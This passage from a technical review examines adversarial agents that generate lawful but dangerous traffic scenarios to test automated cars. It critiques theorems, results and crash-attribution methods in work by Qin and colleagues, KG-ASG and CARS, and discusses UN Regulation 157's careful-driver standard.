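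A fixed ranking is also too rigid for some traffic. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, ranks groups of rules for the tested car, and every rule in a higher group takes precedence over those in a lower one. In its example, making progress may outrank road-compliance rules for an ambulance on duty, so the ambulance can temporarily drive against the flow of traffic. An adversarial ambulance would need a different value of $M$ for the same manoeuvre.

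### Reusing an adversary from a new start

Qin and colleagues prove three theorems about when a trained adversary will keep working. The simplest assumes that training has reached the optimal value function $V^\star$, and that the adversary has found a lawful failure from start $x_0$ with robustness $\tau>0$. Take another start $x_0'$ whose value differs by less than $\delta$. If $\delta<\gamma^T\rho_{\max}$, the adversary can obey every rule from there too, and the robustness of the failure is at least

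$$\tau-\frac{\delta}{\gamma^T}.$$

In the proof, the lawful failure has value $\gamma^T\tau$, which is positive, while a run that breaks a rule has value at most $-\gamma^T\rho_{\max}$. These values differ by more than $\delta$, so a start with nearly the same value as $x_0$ can't lead to a violation.

With 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, as in the cruise-control test, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.82. If $\rho_{\max}$ is 5, compliance carries over to starts whose values differ by up to 4.1. The margin for the failure itself is much smaller. The cars are 4.54 metres long, so they touch when their front bumpers are 4.54 metres apart, and a failure can't have a robustness much above 0.16. If $\tau$ is 0.15, the theorem guarantees another failure only if the values differ by less than about 0.12.

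"Nearby" in this theorem means similar in value, not close on the road. In a deterministic simulation, the value of a start is the discounted score of the best run from it, so the theorem amounts to little more than saying that similar scores mean similar outcomes. A tester with a good estimate of the values can still use it to pick out promising starts without simulating all of them.

Since training normally stops before the values are optimal, the next theorem allows for errors. If the learned values lie within $\alpha$ of the optimum everywhere and differ by at most $\beta$ between the two starts, the guaranteed robustness is

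$$\tau-\frac{2\alpha+\beta}{\gamma^T}.$$

The error bound $\alpha$ is hard to obtain. Qin and colleagues cite value iteration as a method that provides one, but it does not scale to large problems, and they acknowledge that deep Q-learning may not converge at all. The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that the best possible adversary could cause a failure from the new start, and an adversary with imperfect values may not find that attack.

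To test their theorem, they froze the cruise-control adversary and ran it from new starting points whose learned values were close to that of a known failure.

| Largest difference in value, $\beta$ | Guaranteed robustness | New starts tested | Starts that led to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) |
| 0.2 | −0.089 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) |
| 0.5 | −0.455 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) |
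| 1 | −1.067 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) |
| 2 | −2.289 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) |

In the first row the guarantee is positive, so all 1,225 starts should have led to a failure, but 33 did not. Qin and colleagues compare the guarantee with the average robustness, which lies above it in every row, but the theorem covers each start separately. The published bounds imply that $\tau-2\alpha/\gamma^T\approx 0.156$. Since $\tau$ can hardly exceed 0.16, Qin and colleagues seem to have set $\alpha$ to about zero. The 33 exceptions suggest that the real error was larger.

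The empirical results in the table are more impressive than the theorem. The number of failures stays at 1,565 from the second row down. If the wider samples contain the narrower ones, as this suggests, none of the 1,938 starts added beyond a difference of 0.2 led to a failure. The learned values separated dangerous starts from harmless ones very well.

### Changes to the tested car

The last theorem covers a modified system under test, for example after a software update. It relies on an approximate bisimulation, which pairs states of the old and new systems that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. From any pair, whatever action the adversary takes, each next state that either system can reach must be paired with one that the other can reach. Two simulations that start in paired states therefore stay within $\epsilon$ of each other. If the original failure had a robustness $\tau$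 greater than $\epsilon$, the modified car fails too.

In the cruise-control test, $\tau$ is at most about 0.16 metres, so the theorem covers only updates that change the distance between the cars by less than that throughout the run. Many software changes would exceed this limit. The adversary may well still defeat the updated car, but the tester has to run the test to find out.

According to the theorem, the adversary also still obeys its rules, but this needs an extra condition. The theorem requires the pairing to include the quantities in the tested car's specification, but not those in the adversary's rules. An adversary driving at 29.95 m/s under a limit of 30 has a margin of only 0.05. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the failure could carry over while the adversary breaks the speed limit. Every rule needs a margin greater than $\epsilon$, just as the failure does.

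### Why the rules can still be broken

All three theorems assume the adversary has already found a lawful failure, so they don't constrain its behaviour during training. The training method also requires violations to be possible. In every state, the adversary takes each action with at least some small probability, including actions that break a rule, and it is penalised only at the end of the episode.

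In 2019, Qin and colleagues used this randomness to prove that the adversary will eventually find a failure if one exists. Any sequence of $N$ actions has a probability of at least $p^N$, where $p$ is the minimum probability of an action. With $p=0.1$ and 20 steps, this lower bound is $10^{-20}$, so finding the failure could take longer than any tester can wait. The proof also allows failures in which the adversary breaks the rules.

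After training, the agent in the 2023 version always takes its most probable action, which removes random violations but leaves any that it has learned. The paper nevertheless lists a reward that "guarantees" compliance among its contributions. The 2019 version is more careful and states that the agent might break its rules. It proposes using a solver to search for violations and retraining the agent on whatever the solver finds, but neither version does this. Qin and colleagues also knew that illegal actions could be masked at every step, but preferred to let the agent explore and learn the rules.

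### Results on a grid

The grid chase tests whether the adversary's skill transfers. In the 2023 version, Qin and colleagues trained a pursuer on a four-by-four grid against an evader that could move two cells at a time. The pursuer caught the evader from 163 of the 240 possible starts (67.9%). Pursuers with random policies succeeded in about 10% of their attempts, both when ten were tested and when twenty were.

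Without retraining, the pursuer succeeded from 70.3% of starts on a five-by-five grid but only 9.3% on a ten-by-ten grid, where a random pursuer managed 0.3%. It did slightly better against faster evaders, succeeding from 72.5% of starts when the evader moved three or four cells at a time. This may be due more to the evader than to the pursuer. The evader follows simple hand-written rules and falls back on a fixed direction when its chosen move would leave the grid, which happens more often with longer moves.

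They also divided each cell of a ten-by-ten grid into smaller cells for the evader, while the pursuer kept the policy it had learned on the coarse grid. The pursuer still succeeded from 89% of random starts when $\epsilon$ was 3 and from 78% when $\epsilon$ was 5.

Comparison with a random pursuer is a good check that the chase isn't trivial, but it doesn't measure the effect of the rules. That would require a comparison with an adversary trained without rules, or one with a mask, which neither version includes.

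### Cruise control

The driving experiments use CARLA, a simulator with realistic graphics. In the cruise-control test, the adversary is the lead car on a single lane and chooses among three accelerations. The tested car sets its throttle from the distance $d$ and the two speeds,

$$u=K_p(d-d_{\text{safe}})+K_d(v_{\text{adv}}-v_{\text{ego}}),$$

limited to what the throttle allows. The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ determine how strongly it reacts to the distance and to the speed difference. The adversary must stay between a minimum speed and the speed limit.

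The adversary caused a failure in about 55% of training episodes. In the 2019 version, a table of action values succeeded in 130 of 233 episodes (55.8%) and a neural network in 128 (54.9%). The 2023 version gives 55.79% and 54.8%. The two methods differed mainly in speed, with the network taking 1.9 hours and the table 4.8.

The tested controller is fairly easy to make fail. As described in the 2023 version, the car aims for a distance of $d_{\text{safe}}=4.7$ metres and fails at anything shorter, so the slightest overshoot is a failure. At that distance, only 16 centimetres separate the two cars. The 2019 version has separate symbols for the target and failure distances. It sets the failure distance at 4.74 metres but doesn't give a value for the target.

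The adversary's rules are also lenient. They include a minimum speed because stopping on a motorway is illegal, but the 2023 version sets it at 0.1, presumably in metres per second. The adversary can therefore brake to 0.36 km/h in an open lane and still satisfy its formula. A robustness value measures compliance with the formula precisely, but designers still have to choose a formula that matches the law.

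The 2019 version plots four outcomes separately during training: the adversary succeeds or fails, with or without breaking a rule. A tester can therefore see how many of the failures occurred without the adversary breaking a rule, which the collision rates of Chen and colleagues' red team don't show.

### Lane change and the yellow light

In the lane-change test, the adversary starts in the left lane and merges to the right. The tested car predicts the sideways distance between the two cars a short time ahead and brakes hard if that distance is too small. Without a further rule, the adversary can always win by steering into the tested car's side, so Qin and colleagues require the adversary to be ahead of the tested car when it merges.

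The 2023 version gives this rule as $d_{\text{long}}>d_{\text{safe}}$, where $d_{\text{long}}$ is the distance along the road, and labels it a condition on the initial position. If it applied only at the start, the adversary could drop back later and hit the tested car's side. If it applied throughout, the tested car could never fail, because failure requires the straight-line distance $\sqrt{d_{\text{long}}^2+d_{\text{lat}}^2}$ to fall below $d_{\text{safe}}$, and that distance is never smaller than $d_{\text{long}}$. Applying the condition when the adversary begins to cross into the lane would be closer to the stated purpose. The 2019 version only requires the adversary to stay in front, which rules out side collisions but still allows the tested car to run into the adversary's rear.

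According to the 2023 version, 71% of episodes ended in a collision after 106 episodes of training, and 75.8% after 371. But the two versions give several of the same figures for different experiments.

| Length of training | Experiment in the 2019 version | Experiment in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| 106 episodes, 2.5 hours | cruise control with an easier goal, 71.7% | lane change, 71% |
| 206 episodes, 4.7 hours | cruise control with an easier goal, 72.3% | lane change, 72.35% |
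| 162 episodes, 1.9 hours | lane change, 59.9% | yellow light, about 60% |
| About 250 episodes, 2.6 hours | lane change, 64.3% | yellow light, 64% |

The easier goal was to bring the cars within 5.5 metres. The running times agree to within about a hundredth of an hour, so these are almost certainly the same training runs, mislabelled in one of the versions. The success rate for lane changes could therefore be either about 60% to 64% or about 71% to 76%.

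These rates are cumulative, so they include the early episodes in which the adversary was still learning. In the 2019 figures for the easier goal, it succeeded in 76 of the first 106 episodes, 73 of the next 100 and 83 of the 100 after that. Its success rate at the end of training was therefore higher than the overall rate of 75.8%.

The yellow-light test produced the most instructive failure. The light turns yellow when the adversary is 30 metres away, and red two seconds later. The adversary may not run the red light but tries to make the car behind it do so. In the plotted run, the adversary cleared the junction while the light was still yellow. The tested car followed at an appropriate distance, braked too late and was caught in the junction on red, though the cars never touched. To cover 30 metres in two seconds, the adversary has to average 15 m/s (54 km/h), an ordinary speed on many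 main roads.

These experiments do little to test the ranking of rules. The adversary has at most two rules at a time, and in the cruise-control test the 2019 version gives both the same priority.

### Formulas as costs, shields and final checks

A temporal-logic rule can also serve as the cost in a constrained decision process. *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, does this for an ordinary driving agent, using recordings from German motorways. The agent incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it breaks any of three sets of rules, on safe distance, needless braking and speed. The rules use operators that refer only to the past, such as "at least once in the last few seconds", so the program can check compliance at every step, whereas a formula that refers to the future may stay undecided until the end of the run.

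One of their rules addresses a difficulty in the emergency-braking scenario, where an action filter must determine whether a lead car's braking is justified. The rule allows a car to brake abruptly only if there is a vehicle ahead and either the gap to that vehicle is unsafe or the car's braking isn't abrupt relative to that vehicle's. A red-team car with an empty road ahead could therefore never brake abruptly. The rule would also forbid braking abruptly for a child on the road, because it considers only vehicles in front.

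Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff set the cost limit at 7.5, which without discounting allows 0.3 seconds of violations in a 40-second scenario. Their method applies the limit to the average cost of the worst runs, whereas an ordinary budget applies to all runs together. The trained agents complied with all the rules at a rate of about 0.9. When the researchers set the limit to zero to make the rules hard constraints, training did not converge.

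A shield can enforce rules while the agent is still learning. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a monitor checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any it can't validate with one from a fallback policy. Experts write the shield's specification in a special language, and a program converts it into the shield and a list of statements that someone has to prove. The shield can also learn about its surroundings from measurements, within a small limit on the probability of error, typically one in a million. The design keeps the agent from measuring the same quantity repeatedly and using only the most favourable result. This precaution would also suit adversarial agents, which the paper doesn't cover, because an adversary gains from any measurement that makes an illegal gap between cars look legal.

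Two systems from 2026 use temporal logic to generate dangerous scenes. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues, 2026) combines formulas for safety and realism with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned how several road users move together. The formulas can refer to road users' relative positions as well as to time. Part of the scenes' realism comes from staying close to the recorded driving in the training data.

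*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) assigns every clause of a formula to one road user, such as the attacker. A language model drafts the clauses from a description. A separate program then checks each clause's assignment and whether causes precede effects, and sends faulty drafts for repair. The rule that binds the attacker is fixed for each type of scenario, so the language model can't loosen it. The system works out the attack before the tested car's response, so the response can't cancel the attack or draw it closer. A monitor then accepts only scenes that satisfy the whole specification.

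This design needs no weights or penalties for the clauses, so it avoids giving a harmless lawful run the same score as a violation. A scene that breaks a rule takes some computing time and is then discarded. Training a driving program on the accepted scenes reduced its failures in critical situations more than training it on the unedited originals did.

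## Rule checks and responsibility for the collision

An adversary can obey every rule and still cause a crash that no driver could have avoided, which is not evidence of a fault in the tested car. Two systems from May 2026 each address part of this problem. KG-ASG checks whether the adversarial cars drove lawfully, and CARS checks whether a good driver in the tested car's place would have avoided the crash.

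### Generating, rejecting and trying again

In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) generate whole paths for up to three adversarial cars. They rebuild recorded traffic scenes in a simulator, keep the first second of each scene and rewrite the next eight seconds. A motion-prediction program produces 32 possible paths for each adversarial car.

A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, assigns the roles. It specifies a type of collision, one primary adversary that should cause it, and at most two support vehicles. The support vehicles occupy the space the tested car might escape into, but must not touch the car.

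A checker then tests each complete path against four conditions: road layout, traffic signals and right of way, limits on speed and acceleration, and safe interaction with other vehicles. A scenario passes only if every adversarial path meets all four. Only the primary adversary may hit the tested car. Checking complete paths avoids the dead ends that can occur with an action mask. If a path leads lawfully towards a barrier and then into it, the program discards the whole path.

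The program runs each accepted scenario against the tested controller, which may brake or steer. If the car escapes, the program targets the path the car actually drove and adjusts the scenario. If the car braked early, the program delays the threat to leave less braking distance. If the car swerved, the program strengthens the block at the side. If the cars reached the conflict point at different times, the program realigns their arrival. It retries up to five times, and on the last retry it also tries small lawful changes to the end of the primary adversary's path.

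In the algorithm as printed, a rejected scenario uses up a round but changes neither the target path nor the remedy, so a deterministic generator would propose the same scenario again.

### What the rule checks change

The table shows results against a car that replays its recorded drive.

| Checks in force | Successful attacks | Forward acceleration violations | Sideways acceleration violations | Road departures | Signal violations |
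|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% | 25.4% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Traffic rules | 92.6% | 89.8% | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Physical limits | 84.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% | 0% |

The traffic rules removed the signal violations and reduced success by less than four points. But they raised forward acceleration violations from 58.8% to 89.8%. The lawful attacks therefore involved more abrupt driving, which a tester would have missed by checking only the traffic code.

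Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe the checks as hard gates, which should leave no violations. But with both checks in force, 13.0% and 19.4% remain for the two kinds of acceleration. The checker may use looser limits than the measurement, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adding traffic rules to the physical limits also raised success by eight points, which is odd because a stricter filter can only shrink the choice of paths. Something else, perhaps the ranking of the paths, probably changed too.

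The rule about who may hit the tested car had a clearer effect. Without the language model, but with the same number of adversarial cars, 93.0% of attacks succeeded and 43.6% of the samples contained collisions with several cars. With the full system, 92.6% of attacks succeeded and no samples contained such collisions. The gates seem to account for most of this improvement. When they were removed but the language model and the scoring of paths by role were kept, the primary adversary produced valid attacks in only 68.8% of cases, compared with 92.2% for the full system.

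Attacks succeeded much less often against controllers that react.

| Tested controller | Without retries | With up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Car-following rules | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Cruise control | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| "Expert" controller | 39.0% | 53.0% |

The retries roughly doubled the computing time, from 5.5 to 10.9 seconds per scene. The experiment has no comparison with five retries made without the feedback, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

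In KG-ASG, "attribution" means identifying which car hit the tested vehicle, not determining fault. The retry loop may make fault harder to establish. If the tested car avoids a crash by braking early, the program postpones the threat, and it can keep doing so until braking no longer helps. Meanwhile, the support vehicles legally block the car's other escape routes. Some of the additional successes may therefore be crashes that a careful driver would also have had.

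### The careful and competent driver

To separate these cases, a tester needs a standard for what the tested car should have managed. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets one for automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The automated car must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it in simulation.

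*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, the paper that presents CARS, turns this into a test. If the tested car crashes on an adversary's path $\tau$, the program replays the encounter with a reference driver in control:

$$I_{\text{attr}}(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the tested car crashes and the reference driver does not}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

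A collision with the value 1 is attributable to the tested car. The answer depends on the reference driver, and CARS uses three.

The main one is the fuzzy safety model, which appears in the regulation's annex. "Fuzzy" means that it grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1. A proactive score, PFS, rises when the driver might be unable to stop comfortably if the other car braked hard. A critical score, CFS, rises when a collision is imminent at the present speeds and accelerations. With the regulation's values, the driver brakes, in m/s², at

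$$b=\begin{cases}4\,\text{PFS} & \text{if CFS}=0\\ 4+2\,\text{CFS} & \text{if CFS}>0.\end{cases}$$

The braking starts after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and builds up gradually. If a car moving at 40 km/h cuts in ahead of one moving at 60 km/h, the rear car in the fuzzy model brakes gently once the gap is below about 42 metres, at 4 m/s² when the gap is 29 metres, and at the model's maximum of 6 m/s² when it is 6.7 metres.

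In the Japanese model, the driver reacts later and brakes harder. The driver recognises a cut-in only after the other car has strayed 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, and treats it as dangerous only if the TTC is below two seconds, which is a gap of 11 metres in the same example. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and reaches a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

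The third reference is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose safe-distance formula Corso and colleagues used in their reward. RSS defines a safe envelope around the car, so its assumptions differ from those of the two driver models.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) applied the regulation's two models to 38 near-crashes recorded in everyday driving. Both models behaved rather differently from the drivers involved, and one generally braked later. A reference driver that brakes too late will crash where a person would not, so using it as the benchmark can excuse a fault in the tested car.

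The rules have also become broader. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. But according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass marks.

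Under a proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the competent and careful driver would be a general comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single approach would be considered better in advance. A manufacturer that presented attributable crashes as evidence would therefore have to defend its choice of reference driver. Regulation 157 continues alongside the new rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists further amendments for a vote in March 2027.

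### How CARS builds a collision

CARS controls one adversarial car at a time and can change which one during a run. At every step it scores the surrounding vehicles on 13 measurements, including distance, closing speed and time to collision. A vehicle takes over as adversary only after ranking first for five consecutive steps, or half a second, which prevents rapid switching. In tests, CARS ranked the labelled adversary first in 83.0% of cases and among the top three in 97.8%. Between 12% and 16% of runs needed a switch.

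A diffusion model then plans the adversary's acceleration and turning for the next two seconds. During training, the developers add random noise to recorded driving and the model learns to remove it. To produce a new plan, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the map and the past movements of nearby vehicles.

For each moment in the plan, the model combines eight bell curves, so it can represent "merge ahead" and "merge behind" as separate options. A single bell curve would tend to average them into a manoeuvre that no driver would choose.

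The model initially imitates ordinary traffic. A reinforcement-learning stage makes it hostile by treating each cleaning step as an action in a Markov decision process. The state is the partly cleaned plan together with the traffic situation, and PPO makes cleaning steps more likely if they led to a well-rewarded drive. The reward is

$$R=w_1R_{\text{progress}}+w_2R_{\text{side}}+w_3R_{\text{closing}}+R_{\text{hit}}-\lambda_{\text{time}}.$$

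The first three terms reward the adversary for approaching along the road, for having a small lateral gap and for narrowing that gap. The fourth is a bonus for a collision, and the last penalises delay.

None of these terms involves the reference driver. The CARS paper calls its objective attribution-aware, but the published reward gives the same bonus for an unavoidable crash as for an avoidable one. The developers establish blame afterwards by replay.

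The most likely remaining explanation for the high attribution rates is that the adversary drives gently, and its gradual approach gives a careful driver time to respond. The adversary's peak acceleration averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.1 m/s² for STRIVE, an earlier generator, and 28.9 m/s² for a simple program that steers along a curve to intercept the tested car.

### How many crashes were attributable

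The main test used city scenes from Boston and Singapore and produced 408 collisions. The tested car was responsible for 88.7% of them under the fuzzy model, 79.7% under the Japanese model and 97.1% under RSS. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the tested car is held responsible depends on which model the tester picks as the reference driver.

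The table compares CARS with three other methods, including a generator called SafeSim. The crash numbers are estimates calculated from the published counts and percentages. A time step counts as infeasible if the adversary exceeds a limit on acceleration, sideways acceleration or how quickly its acceleration changes.

| Method | Crashes, about | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS | Infeasible time steps |
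|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Interception program | 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS with one bell curve | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

STRIVE caused about as many crashes as CARS, but the fuzzy model attributed only 30 of them to the tested car, compared with 362 for CARS. Crash counts alone would not show this difference. SafeSim's attribution rate is based on only about 29 crashes, so its standard error is roughly nine percentage points, but the gap to CARS is far larger. The eight distributions also appear to matter, since attribution roughly halved when the developers replaced them with one.

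Over a third of the crashes that the fuzzy model would have avoided were "easy", meaning that braking at up to about 3.4 m/s² would have prevented them. These crashes may reflect the tested planner more than the adversary, because a mature driving system should rarely fail such encounters. Attribution stayed at 87.8% and 86.0% when the developers substituted two other planners without retraining the adversary.

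The replay method has a flaw that could inflate these rates. As printed, it subtracts the reference driver's braking from the tested car's recorded speed, which already reflects any braking by that car. If the tested car slowed by 5 m/s before the impact and the reference driver would slow by 8 m/s, the replayed car slows by 13 m/s. The reference driver may then avoid a crash only because the replay also includes the tested car's braking.

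The developers argue that at least 88.7% of the crashes were avoidable, because the reference driver can only brake and a real driver could also steer. This holds if the replayed braking is physically possible, but the double counting could mean that it is not. The replay also keeps the adversary's path fixed, so a crash counts as avoidable if the reference driver avoids a collision with the adversary on that path, even if an adversary that reacted would still have caused one.

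The share of crashes classed as avoidable under the fuzzy model fell to 76.4% on Chinese motorways and to 57.5% at a German roundabout, where it was 52.0% under the Japanese model and 70.7% under RSS. Some of the other 42.5% of the roundabout crashes may still have been avoidable, because the fuzzy model's driver responds to a car from the side only if that car is already completely ahead, moving closer and travelling more slowly. If a car enters the roundabout alongside, the model's driver doesn't brake, whereas a person would probably slow down.

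Regulation 157 provides the model for lane keeping on separated carriageways. Roundabouts and the city scenes behind the 88.7% figure are both well outside that purpose, although braking along a fixed path fits many of the city conflicts better than those at roundabouts.

### Four kinds of collision

CARS checks that its adversary's movements are physically possible, but its published method doesn't check whether they obey traffic law. Its examples include a car drifting across a lane boundary and a side impact at nearly a right angle. KG-ASG checks traffic law but not whether the tested car could have avoided the collision. Collisions can be divided into four kinds by whether the adversary obeyed the law and whether the tested car could have avoided the collision.

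| Adversary's conduct | Could a careful driver avoid the crash? | Example | Legality filter | Attribution check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Yes | The car ahead brakes hard for an obstacle, 27 metres in front of a car at 60 km/h | keeps | keeps |
| Legal | No | The car ahead changes lane and reveals a broken-down vehicle 30 metres away | keeps | discards |
| Illegal but foreseeable | Yes | A car at 40 km/h cuts in over a solid line, 15 metres in front of a car at 60 km/h | removes | keeps |
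| Illegal | No | A car runs a red light from behind a lorry, 10 metres in front of a car at 60 km/h | removes | discards |

In the first case, Regulation 157 requires an automated car that was keeping its minimum distance to avoid the collision even if the car ahead brakes with full force. In the second, the driver in the fuzzy model needs about 40 metres to stop from 60 km/h and has only 30. In the third, the gap shrinks by about nine metres before the speeds match, so the driver avoids the collision with about six metres left. In the fourth, the car covers the 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, before the driver's foot reaches the brake.

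A legality filter thus removes illegal crashes that are avoidable, which are useful, as well as those that are unavoidable, which are worthless. It also lets through legal but unavoidable crashes. Chen and colleagues' collision rate of up to 85% could include any number of these, even if the filter on their red team worked perfectly.

If both kinds of legal crash earn the same reward during training, an adversary will learn whichever is easier to cause. Boxing in the tested car may well be easier than finding a fault in its software. A tester could correct this by running the replay during training and giving the collision bonus only for attributable crashes. Only runs that ended in a crash would need a replay.

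An attribution check without a legality filter can count bizarre behaviour by the adversary as a fault in the tested car. If the adversary reverses down a motorway and the reference driver would have stopped in time, the crash counts as the tested car's fault. Regulation 157 partly supports that verdict, because besides banning foreseeable and preventable collisions, it requires the car to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. But a developer with limited time would probably fix failures in ordinary traffic first.

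### Drivers who break the law

The main objection to lawful adversaries is that real drivers break the law and automated cars have to cope with them. The 2023 text of UN Regulation 157 requires automated cars to allow for speeding. Before changing lane, an automated car that detects no vehicle behind it must assume that one is just beyond its sensor range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h.

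The automated car may not force the approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, or let the gap fall below the distance that it travels itself in one second. If its own speed is $v_a$ and the approaching car's is $v_b$, the gap it needs is

$$d=0.4\,(v_b-v_a)+\frac{(v_b-v_a)^2}{2\times 3}+1.0\,v_a.$$

Suppose the automated car travels at 80 km/h where the limit is 100. The gap must be at least 30 metres if the approaching driver keeps to the limit, and at least 60 metres if that driver is travelling at 130 km/h. An automated car that could see only 40 metres behind would leave too little room for the speeding driver, though enough for any driver within the limit. An adversary that had to respect the speed limit could therefore not expose this fault, however long it trained.

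A 2025 amendment restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). The amendment also makes the automated car responsible for handling the speeds others actually drive.

The regulation's cut-in rule supports the same conclusion. It applies whether or not the other driver had a right to cut in. If a car at 40 km/h moves in front of an automated car at 60 km/h and holds its speed, the automated car must avoid a collision from any gap above about 4.5 metres, provided the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At 60 km/h, the automated car must normally keep 26.7 metres from the vehicle ahead. A mask that made the adversary keep a similar distance would rule out many of the cut-ins in which the regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision.

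One argument for lawful adversaries is that they isolate the tested system's own faults. If the adversary was speeding before a crash, the developer can blame the speeding. The developer can't make that argument if the adversary broke no rule and a careful driver would have avoided the crash. Lawful tests may also uncover a wider range of faults. An adversary that is free to break rules will tend to settle on its most effective violation, and may never expose the tested car's poor reaction to an ordinary merge.

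This reply is convincing only if the tester also checks that the crash was avoidable, because a lawful adversary can still leave a faultless car with no way to avoid a collision. It also doesn't address the short-sighted lane change. It is a good reason to start with lawful adversaries, but it doesn't justify testing only with them.

A tester could then relax one rule at a time. The tester might let the adversary exceed the speed limit by up to 30 km/h while the mask still enforced signals, lane markings and safe gaps. If a new attributable failure appeared, the tester would know that the car had been relying on other drivers to obey the limit. How much testing each violation deserves depends on how often people commit it and how often it leads to crashes. Neither KG-ASG nor CARS measures these frequencies.
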